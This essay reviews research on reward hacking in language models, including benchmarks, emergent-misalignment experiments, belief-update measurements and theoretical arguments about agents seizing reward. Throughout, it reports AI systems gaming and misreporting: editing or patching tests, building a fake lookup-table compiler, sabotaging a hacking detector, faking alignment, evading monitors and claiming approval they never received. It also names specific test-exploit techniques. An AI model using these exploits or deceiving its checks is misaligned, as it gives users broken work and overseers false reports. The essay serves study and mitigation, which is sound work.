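Besides making models more capable, reinforcement learning could make them more willing to hack. Thaman's main evidence is a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was much higher on all four types of task.

The comparison can't show what caused the gap, because everything after pretraining differed. DeepSeek trained V3 largely on examples of good responses, which show a model how an assistant normally behaves. R1-Zero skipped that stage and received a lot of reinforcement learning instead. The gap could come from the extra reinforcement learning, the missing examples, or R1-Zero's greater skill at the tasks. Separating these effects would take at least two more versions of the model, one with both kinds of training and one with neither.

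DeepSeek's finished R1 model had both kinds of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that R1 hacked 56% more often than V3. This figure comes from different tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23-fold gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but it is far smaller. The training that R1-Zero lacked may therefore account for much of its behaviour.

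Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link to rate its work, and hacking meant leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. A data entry agent had to summarise several articles, but one was missing, and the agent could pass an automatic check by inventing a summary of it.

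The rate of reward hacking was higher after reasoning training in all four pairs of models tested, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that had hacked 10% of the time would now do so between 13% and 27% of the time. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. One possible reason for the larger increase in coding is that developers did much of the training on coding tasks, where models may have encountered similar exploits.

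The exploits were deliberately easy, so that differences would reflect willingness to cheat more than skill. This didn't fully work, because some of the models without reasoning training made too little progress on data entry to cheat at it. The models' training also differed in ways other than reinforcement learning. The closest match was a pair of OLMo models, the earlier of which had already learned to reason by copying other models' written reasoning. That pair had the smallest increase, 32%, but the copied reasoning came from R1 and a similar model, so the earlier model might have picked up some hacking habits from it.

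Giving a trained model more time to think had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models hacked as much or more with no reasoning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward hacking, even with an exploitable checker. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried to produce reward hacking on purpose by building about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. It tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for exploits.

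EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of exploits and tested them on new kinds of exploits. When the instructions asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find them, each finding about 35%. When the instructions didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

### When there is no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. This sets s to zero, so a stronger model gets no credit for being better at honest work.

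Under these conditions, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 had the highest scores on the original benchmarks and cheated on 76% of software tasks in which one test had a wrong expected result. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the newer Claude models were at least as good at finding exploits, they must have been less likely to use them.

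The rates also depended heavily on the task and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong test. On a version with directly contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change in instructions cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly change scores on the original problems. On larger software tasks, letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task back to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%.

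In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a similar contrast by accident. Nine of their 154 programming problems turned out to have faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly hacked 0.7% to 2.1% of the other 145 problems, but each agent clearly hacked two to four of the nine faulty ones (22% to 44%).

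In a revised version from May 2026, Gabor and colleagues compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks, because the models improved while the test problems stayed the same. In the invented example, their test would record the strong agent's 2% and miss the 33%.

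### Why SpecBench points the other way

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report that stronger models hack less. They asked agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or filtering in a database. Hidden tests combined those features in ways that the program's written description required. They defined reward hacking as the gap between an agent's scores on the visible and hidden tests, so an agent that passed 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a 38-point gap.

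This gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap was about 100% minus the hidden score. The result therefore mainly shows that better models write better software.

The researchers' inspection supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. Either kind of program would mislead a customer who relies on the visible tests, so the gap is a useful measure of how far to trust a passing score. But it is weak evidence of how often a model looks for a way around the task.

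### Reward hacking outside the benchmarks

Evaluations designed to measure capability often turn up more hacking than benchmarks designed to measure hacking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of difficult programming tasks. Rogero cites this figure and METR's later finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model in the same set-up. Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, never hacked on Thaman's standard tasks. One new version is unlikely to have made Anthropic's models so much more dishonest. The tasks were different, and the 80% includes failed attempts to hack.

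Cursor used an AI to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and the AI judged that the model had retrieved the solution in 63% of its successes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus's score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and most of the internet. That drop is better evidence than the AI's judgments because it doesn't depend on guessing how the model reached an answer.

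Rogero adds that Cursor generally found more hacking in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues had found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception, which is a reason to doubt that either company's models always behave better. Cursor sells coding tools and has a commercial interest in how customers compare models, so an independent replication would be useful.

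Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work, drawn from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use. AI judges looked for agents that misrepresented their success and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. The judges found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents claimed approval that they hadn't received, and others disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. At that rate, a programmer who ran ten sessions every working day would see about one severe case of each kind a week.

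These behaviours only partly overlap with reward hacking. An agent might claim success because it misread an error message, for example. The figures also cover a mix of models and users at one time, so they show that the problem occurs in ordinary use but not whether it is growing.

### Gradual trends and sudden jumps

Extrapolating from even a reliable trend might not predict a sudden change. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an early example, using small systems that each learned a single task. More capable systems often earned more of a flawed reward while doing worse on the intended objective, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In a version of the traffic simulation, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramps.

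Language models can also change suddenly during training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the company's Laguna M.1 model improved its SWE-Bench Pro score by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and soon found the exploit.

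Such jumps make sense if the model has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Until then, f is close to zero, so the jump can't be predicted from the hack rate. After the first success, a method such as GRPO strongly reinforces the exploit because it gives rare successes extra weight.

### What would settle the frequency question

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable models hack more often. Thaman's and Roth's rankings show little relationship between capability and hacking, and Anthropic's newer, more capable models hacked less on several tests. There is much stronger evidence that a given model hacks more when its tasks get harder or when it runs out of honest ways to complete them. Reasoning training also seems to have made the models of 2024 and 2025 hack more often, though no comparison has isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.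 Users tend to give better agents harder work, so hacking could become more common in practice even if it becomes rarer on any fixed set of tasks.

To settle whether reward hacking grows with capability, researchers would need to follow one model through training and test saved copies at regular intervals. The tasks would range widely in difficulty, and each would have a sealed version with no exploits and an open version with known ones. Researchers would use the sealed version to measure how often each copy could succeed honestly. They would test each copy's ability to find exploits by asking it to look for them, as EleutherAI did. They would then give it the open version with ordinary instructions and measure how often it used the exploits.

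Researchers could then test each copy on tasks it could solve honestly half the time. If the later copies still hacked more, the cause would be better exploit-finding or greater willingness to hack, and the other measurements would show which. If all the copies hacked equally often, task difficulty would explain most of the change. To find out whether rewarded hacks caused any rise in willingness, researchers could repeat the training with a checker that had no known exploits.

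Reliably telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate would take about 1,140 attempts per copy (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). At the $5 to $50 per episode that Thaman reports, testing each copy would cost about $5,700 to $57,000 at each level of difficulty. Developers could afford this, and only they have saved copies of their best models. Outside researchers could repeat the approach of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* on new sessions each year, if they adjusted for changes in what people ask agents to do.

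### More elaborate exploits

Good evidence supports the claim that capable models can hack in more elaborate ways. DeepMind's early examples, such as the boat going in circles, required only that the system repeat a lucky discovery. By 2025, agents were interfering with the measurement itself. That year, METR found that o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, sometimes replacing the clock function so that its code appeared to run faster. According to Rogero, METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests.

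Agents also look for another route when the first is blocked. Rogero describes Qwen agents that used different commands after their developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, where the solutions were available. The most serious case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which hundreds of agents worked together over many steps.

Part of this progression comes from the agents' environments, since an agent in a boat race has no files to search or tests to steal, however capable it is. The examples are also a selection of the most striking cases, and nobody has scored exploits from successive models on a common scale of difficulty.

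A model that is good at complicated exploits won't necessarily prefer them. The o3 run that found the log answers used two commands because two were enough, and models in Roth's experiments hacked less when the answer was harder to reach. Habits also differ between developers. When Zhong and colleagues gave models contradictory tests, more than 79% of the Claude models' successful cheating involved changing the tests, despite instructions not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or counting a test's calls to a function in order to return a different answer the second time. Claude Opus 4.1 was a strong enough programmer that it could probably have used these methods too.

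### Whether the damage grows

The average damage per job is the hack rate multiplied by the cost of each hack, so it can rise even when hacks become less frequent. Suppose a middling agent hacks 15% of its jobs and each hack costs $20 to put right, for an average of $3 per job. If a stronger agent hacks only 2% of its jobs, but they are large jobs and each hack costs $2,000, the average is $40.

SpecBench offers some evidence that the gap between visible and hidden test scores can be wider for larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs of over 25,000 lines, where software that passed every visible test failed every hidden one. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some large programs turned out well.

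The most extreme exploit Zhao and colleagues describe was a fake compiler. A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote code that looked up the answers. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run discarded the real compiler because the fake had a higher visible score.

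Hacks in larger projects may also be harder to catch. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. An undetected hack can keep doing damage, because later work may depend on it. A model can also hack repeatedly within a long session. In Roth's experiments with series of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked in one game almost always hacked again.

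The damage a reward hack can do depends on the agent's access as well as the size of its job. An agent confined to a puzzle can spoil only its own score, whereas one that can approve code or reach the internet can harm people who have nothing to do with the task, as the Hugging Face attack did. These cases show that the worst possible outcome has become more serious, but it's unclear whether the average hack has too, because no one has measured the harm from reward hacking across successive generations of agents.

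## What a model learns when its exploits are rewarded

A model that earns reward by editing a test file may learn only to edit test files. Or it may learn reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are likely to earn reward. It would then work out what will pass the check and produce that, whatever the user asked for. The model may also become more willing to deceive and harm people in general, even when doing so earns no reward. Fixing the test stops the exploit but may leave these broader tendencies in place.

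Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by testing the model away from the task where it learned the exploit.

| Situation | Only a trick | Reward-seeking | Readiness to deceive and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task whose checker has a different flaw | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | Probably exploits the flaw |
| The original task, but the model believes that the checker rewards admitting failure | Still uses the trick | Admits failure | Could do either |
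| A conversation with no task and no score | Behaves normally | Behaves normally | May lie about its goals or give harmful advice |

A model can also be a mixture, for example a reward-seeker on programming tasks and an honest assistant elsewhere.

### From coding exploits to sabotage

The best-known evidence for the widest lesson comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a pretrained model and made sure it knew three ways to cheat on programming tests. One exploit ends the program with a success code before any tests run. Another returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The third alters the testing software so that it reports failures as passes. The model learned about these exploits from synthetic training documents in one version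 of the experiment and from its instructions in another.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training, which they had picked because the exploits worked there. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, although nobody had trained it to do so.

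When someone asked the model a simple question, such as what its goals were, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned with its developers' intentions. In one example, the model reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. In other tests, it cooperated with malicious actors. Across the evaluations, 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses combined harmful reasoning with a final answer that looked harmless.

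In the most worrying test, the model worked on the research project itself, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as those of a baseline model that hadn't learned to hack. A trick for passing unit tests can't explain the sabotage, because a weak detector didn't help the model pass any.

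MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well on chat-style evaluations but remained misaligned on agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

One explanation is that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. People who cheat in stories and news reports often lie and sabotage too, so rewarding the cheating may strengthen the whole pattern. The main evidence comes from inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the checker. This prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. Rewarding the same exploits therefore had different effects depending on whether they broke the rules.

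The rates don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The researchers supplied exploits that no programmer would mistake for honest work, and they selected environments where those exploits worked. A model that discovers a subtle flaw by chance might learn something narrower.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless exploits can also teach a model to do harm. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. The training data contained over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a weak scoring method on small tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The trained models exploited scoring methods they hadn't seen before, preferred graders who knew less, and wrote reward functions that gave them high scores when they could write their own.

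All of that fits reward-seeking, but GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about running a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. None of the training examples involved harm of this kind. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the tasks were short and because, in practice, models usually learn exploits through reward rather than by copying a thousand examples.

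### Misbehaviour that appears only when there is a score

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found a narrower pattern. Qi and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers describe it as seeking reward within the current episode, and found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond that episode.

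According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Hacker-Opus did no worse than the regular Opus on tests of alignment that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and placing a clearly visible grader in its environment.

The 2025 model sabotaged research and lied about its goals without any promise of a score, so it had learned something broader than how to pursue a score. The two experiments used different models and training environments, and they don't show which difference mattered. Even so, Hacker-Opus is evidence against the view that rewarding exploits inevitably makes a model malicious everywhere.

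A model that behaves badly only when it expects a grade could still be very dangerous. Firms often tell agents that someone will assess their work, and an agent can encounter test files in almost any software project, so such a model could behave badly in much of its paid work. It might also pass a conversational safety test and then attack a computer system to complete a task.

### Changing what a model believes about its checker

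A reward-seeker and a model that wants to help the user behave identically when the checker rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by changing what models believed about the checker and measuring how much their behaviour shifted to match. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

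Asking the model what it would do isn't enough, and neither is describing the checker's preferences in a prompt. When the researchers tried such a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between checker and user as a test and sided with the user. Another model reasoned that it should side with the user because the graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore taught the model the information through further training. They generated thousands of invented memos, news articles, style guides and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions of the facts. One copy might learn that the checker prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other would learn the reverse. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so neither copy had examples of that behavior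 to imitate.

Suppose the copy that thinks the checker prefers comprehensions uses them in 80% of its programs, and the other copy uses them in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the checker's favour. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero.

The training has to include both preferences. In early trials that included only one, models tended to assume that everyone else agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want to comply. Giving the checker and the user opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

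Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the checker, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the checker instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the checker. That is plausible, but it also means the method's absolute readings are less reliable than changes in them.

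They then tested four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. These copies are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies gave more weight to satisfying the checker relative to satisfying users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented EU law. The weights of those three relative to one another changed comparatively little. The checker's weight clearly rose on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other tasks that the researchers examined closely.

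The promise-keeping task was the clearest test of honesty. To complete it, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then use it anyway. Before the test, one version of each copy learned that the checker rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another version learned the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

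| What the model believed the checker rewarded | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Believing that the checker rewarded completion roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking the promise (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) and multiplied the late copy's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed a similar change.

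The late copy was also the more honest of the two when it believed the checker rewarded honesty. This is unwelcome for anyone who tests models, because a reward-seeker that recognises an honesty test may do very well on it. The late copy's 87% was close to its rate before it read the documents, so most of the difference came from making it believe honesty was rewarded.

The method can also show whether learning one exploit changes a model's behaviour more widely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the test files. Although the documents about coding style never mentioned that exploit, learning it raised the average gap in the checker's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's independent impression was that the training had affected the OpenAI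 model more deeply.

Højmark and colleagues cite other signs that models think about their checkers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview got unauthorised access to correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the checker changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the representation had helped it score well. By the end of one capabilities run at OpenAI, a model's reasoning about grading had become so elaborate that OpenAI said it was difficult to tell even whether the model thought it was in training.

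The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The method may also stop working if models learn to distrust their training documents. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a discussion of the study, raised this possibility, and Højmark and colleagues share the concern. A model that distrusted the documents could look uninterested in reward even if it wasn't.

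### How a trait spreads during training

Measuring reward-seeking before and after training shows that it has grown, but not which rewards were responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be anything that some attempts have and others lack, such as editing a test or mentioning the checker. Researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood developed the framework and tested it on several training pipelines and models. It is meant to let developers find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and remove the cause.

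Work from the previous month shows how such a calculation can go. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change in a population:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

For a language model, the population is all the attempts it might make at a task. An attempt's trait score is z, and w is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The selection term is the covariance (Cov), which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to become more probable. The last term, transmission, covers changes in an attempt's own trait score (Δz), averaged over all attempts. It is zero for a fixed property of the text, such as whether the attempt edits a test file.

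If an update raises each attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage, the selection term becomes very simple. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this form:

change in prevalence per batch = k × q × Ā

Here q is the share of attempts with the trait, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and k is a learning constant for the training recipe. A trait therefore spreads fastest when it is already fairly common and attempts with it score well above average.

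Suppose a model edits the tests in 20% of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, and 90% of those attempts pass. Of the other attempts, 40% pass, so half of all attempts pass. A pass then has an advantage of +1 and a failure has an advantage of −1. The attempts in which the model edits the tests have an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If k is 0.05, one batch raises their share by 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, to 20.8%.

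A trait that doesn't affect the score can also spread if it often accompanies something the checker rewards. Suppose half of the attempts that edit the tests also falsely claim to have checked the work carefully, compared with 10% of the others, and the claim doesn't affect whether an attempt passes. The false claim appears in 18% of attempts, and their average advantage is about +0.36 because so many of them edit the tests. Training on one batch therefore raises the share of attempts with the false claim to about 18.3%.

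| Trait | Share before | Average advantage | Share after one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests | 20% | +0.80 | 20.8% |
| Falsely claims to have checked the work | 18% | +0.36 | 18.3% |

If the developer fixes the checker so that test-editing attempts pass 40% of the time, like the others, both average advantages drop to zero. The two traits then stop spreading but don't disappear. Test-editing becomes rarer only if the checker scores it below average. If test-editing attempts never passed, their share would fall to about 19.3% after one batch.

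These equations have had some success on real models. The Beam developers fitted the learning constant on one run and used a related equation to predict gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs. The predicted gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The developers also used predictions like these to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* studied traits that were patterns of activity inside a model learning school mathematics. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, though the size of the change varied.

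Selection can't increase a trait that no attempt displays, which matters a lot for deception. Yet the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained later sabotaged a detector, which it had no chance to do in its programming tasks. Training on those tasks must have changed something in the model that also affects its behaviour in other situations. Counting visible exploits wouldn't reveal such a change, but tracking internal patterns might if researchers knew which patterns to watch.

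### Would an advanced agent seize its own reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued well before these experiments that a sufficiently advanced learner would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. Their paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, describes a magic box that displays how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to raise the number by improving the world, but the agent could also hold a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera.

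The argument starts from the assumption that an advanced agent can think of explanations for its observations at least as well as people can. The agent will therefore consider both that its reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit all its past experience, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

Next, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent understands the value of information and acts rationally on that understanding. If an experiment takes little effort and could reveal a much better way to get reward, the agent will probably try it.

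The argument also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers want. This assumption is the most open to objection from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Cohen and colleagues treat the agent as working out its goal by asking what produces its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than specifying what a trained model should want. Those computations need not include any thought about reward.

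A coding model trained with GRPO doesn't see its score while it works. If the model passed the tests because it was trying to fix the bug, training strengthens its tendency to try to fix bugs. Such a model might understand that it could take control of the program that checks its work, but not want to. Turner compares this with people who know an addictive drug would feel rewarding but avoid it because they don't want to become someone who cares only about the drug. Training can't reinforce taking control of the checker until the model tries it, and a model that cares about something else has a reason not to try.

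Turner is right that reward doesn't automatically become a model's goal. But it still might in practice, and the o3 results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can make behaviour increasingly sensitive to what earns reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* offers a way to reconcile these points. In this model, training favours a way of thinking to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets it selected, but how likely it was at the start also matters. A desire to satisfy the checker scores as well as a desire to fix bugs when the tests are good, and higher when they are flawed.

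Varied training may add to that advantage. A model could learn a separate trick for each of 80 flawed environments, or learn once to work out what each checker rewards. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, a tendency to think about reward can come to dominate even if it starts out unlikely, provided the training is diverse enough. That the same happens in language models is a hypothesis, and the calculation doesn't show how much diversity a real one would need.

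Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training. A model with some other aim, for example, might pursue high scores only to keep developers from changing it. The method that Højmark and colleagues used can't distinguish such a model from one that values reward for its own sake, since both follow the checker.

If Turner's objection fails for some agent, the rest of Cohen and colleagues' argument applies. They assume that the agent gives up little reward by testing the two explanations. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, the box shows 0.6, and the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the camera determines the reward. If the camera doesn't, the agent loses at most 0.6 of reward by holding up the paper for one step. If it does, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 on each of the other 999 steps. The expected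 gain is about 40 (0.1 × 0.4 × 999), so a rational agent runs the test.

They also assume that an agent with enough possible actions probably has a way to intervene, unless a theoretical argument rules it out. An agent that can only move pieces on a chessboard may have no way to do so, while an agent on the internet could pay or persuade people to help. Finally, they assume that an advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to take the paper away, if winning is possible.

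The catastrophe follows from the agent's efforts to secure its reward. It can always use more energy and materials to protect the camera and make it slightly less likely that someone removes the paper, and people need some of those resources to live. Capping the reward doesn't help, because the agent can keep trying to raise its chance of getting the maximum.

This step needs an agent that cares about reward over a long future. Hacker-Opus apparently cared only about the current episode. Such an agent gains nothing from guarding a camera after its task ends, though it can still do great damage before then. METR thought that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. Longer tasks would also give an agent that cares only about the current episode more time and more reason to gather resources.

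### Reward compared with imitation

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes responds to Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn mainly from experience. He agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but objects that Silver and Sutton have no reward that would make such an agent care whether people live or die.

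"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that users could correct a bad reward. If an agent pursued a narrow goal too far, signs of human concern or distress would lead the system to adjust the reward before much harm occurred. Byrnes replies that an agent trained this way learns to produce signals of approval. A capable agent can do that by doing what people want, but also by deceiving them, manipulating them or stopping them from reporting problems. Human feedback then becomes another checker to exploit. Punishing an agent when it is caught lying has a similar weakness, because the agent can avoid punishment by lying without getting caught.

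Byrnes thinks learning from reward is compatible with kindness. He believes that human compassion comes partly from rewards built into the brain, which respond to other people in ways neuroscience hasn't explained. But he complains that nobody knows how to write a comparable reward for a machine. He also attributes much of the good behaviour of today's language models to their imitation of human writing. On this view, an agent that learned mostly from its own experience would lose that protection.

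*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* disputes the opposing view, that reinforcement learning mainly selects among kinds of character a language model already learned from human text. Under enough training pressure, a model's written reasoning can become less readable and a less faithful account of what it does. You wouldn't expect this if training only made the model more like one person and less like another. Strong training may therefore produce strategies that don't correspond to any human character, though the essay allows that weaker training could still look like a choice among characters.

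Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, also thinks that current training produces models that want high scores. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says that these models increasingly cheat and lie to get those scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He believes that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry a roughly even chance of an AI takeover, though that estimate covers much more than the risk from reinforcement learning.

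Training a model to imitate bad examples can also make it misbehave. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to imitate examples of insecure code, and it began recommending expired medicines to bored users and suggesting theft and violence as ways to make money. Taylor and colleagues also found that imitation led to broad misbehaviour. Hacker-Opus, by contrast, learned its exploits through reinforcement learning and kept its normal ethics when it saw no grader. Imitating a bad example may teach a model that it is the kind of character who does such things, whereas reward on a narrow set of tasks may teach it how to behave on those tasks.

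Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI supplemented its usual training with a small amount that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking, and the model became harder to steer towards harm. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better character, since a reward-seeking model would also do well on benchmarks it recognised as tests.

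The amount of reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter less than what it rewards. When MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented the model from hacking during training, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. But longer training may still increase reward-seeking. Later copies of o3 from the training run focused more on the checker, even though this was ordinary capabilities training and nobody had selected the environments for being exploitable. Byrnes's concern is strongest for agents that learn from the real world for years, because no developer can inspect every reward there in advance.

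## How reward hacking is reduced in training

Developers still choose most of the rewards used in training, and they have several ways to keep a model from learning to exploit them. They can fix the checker, limit how far training pushes the model, or block some of the changes training would make. They can also change how the model interprets its cheating, which may leave the cheating in place but keep it from leading to worse behaviour.

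### Repairing the checker

The simplest way to reduce reward hacking is to remove the exploits. Thaman also ran the Reward Hacking Benchmark in a hardened environment that kept the grader's files out of the agent's reach, protected the code that measured the work, and rejected malformed output. The environment also verified each step and randomised intermediate results to make them harder to fake.

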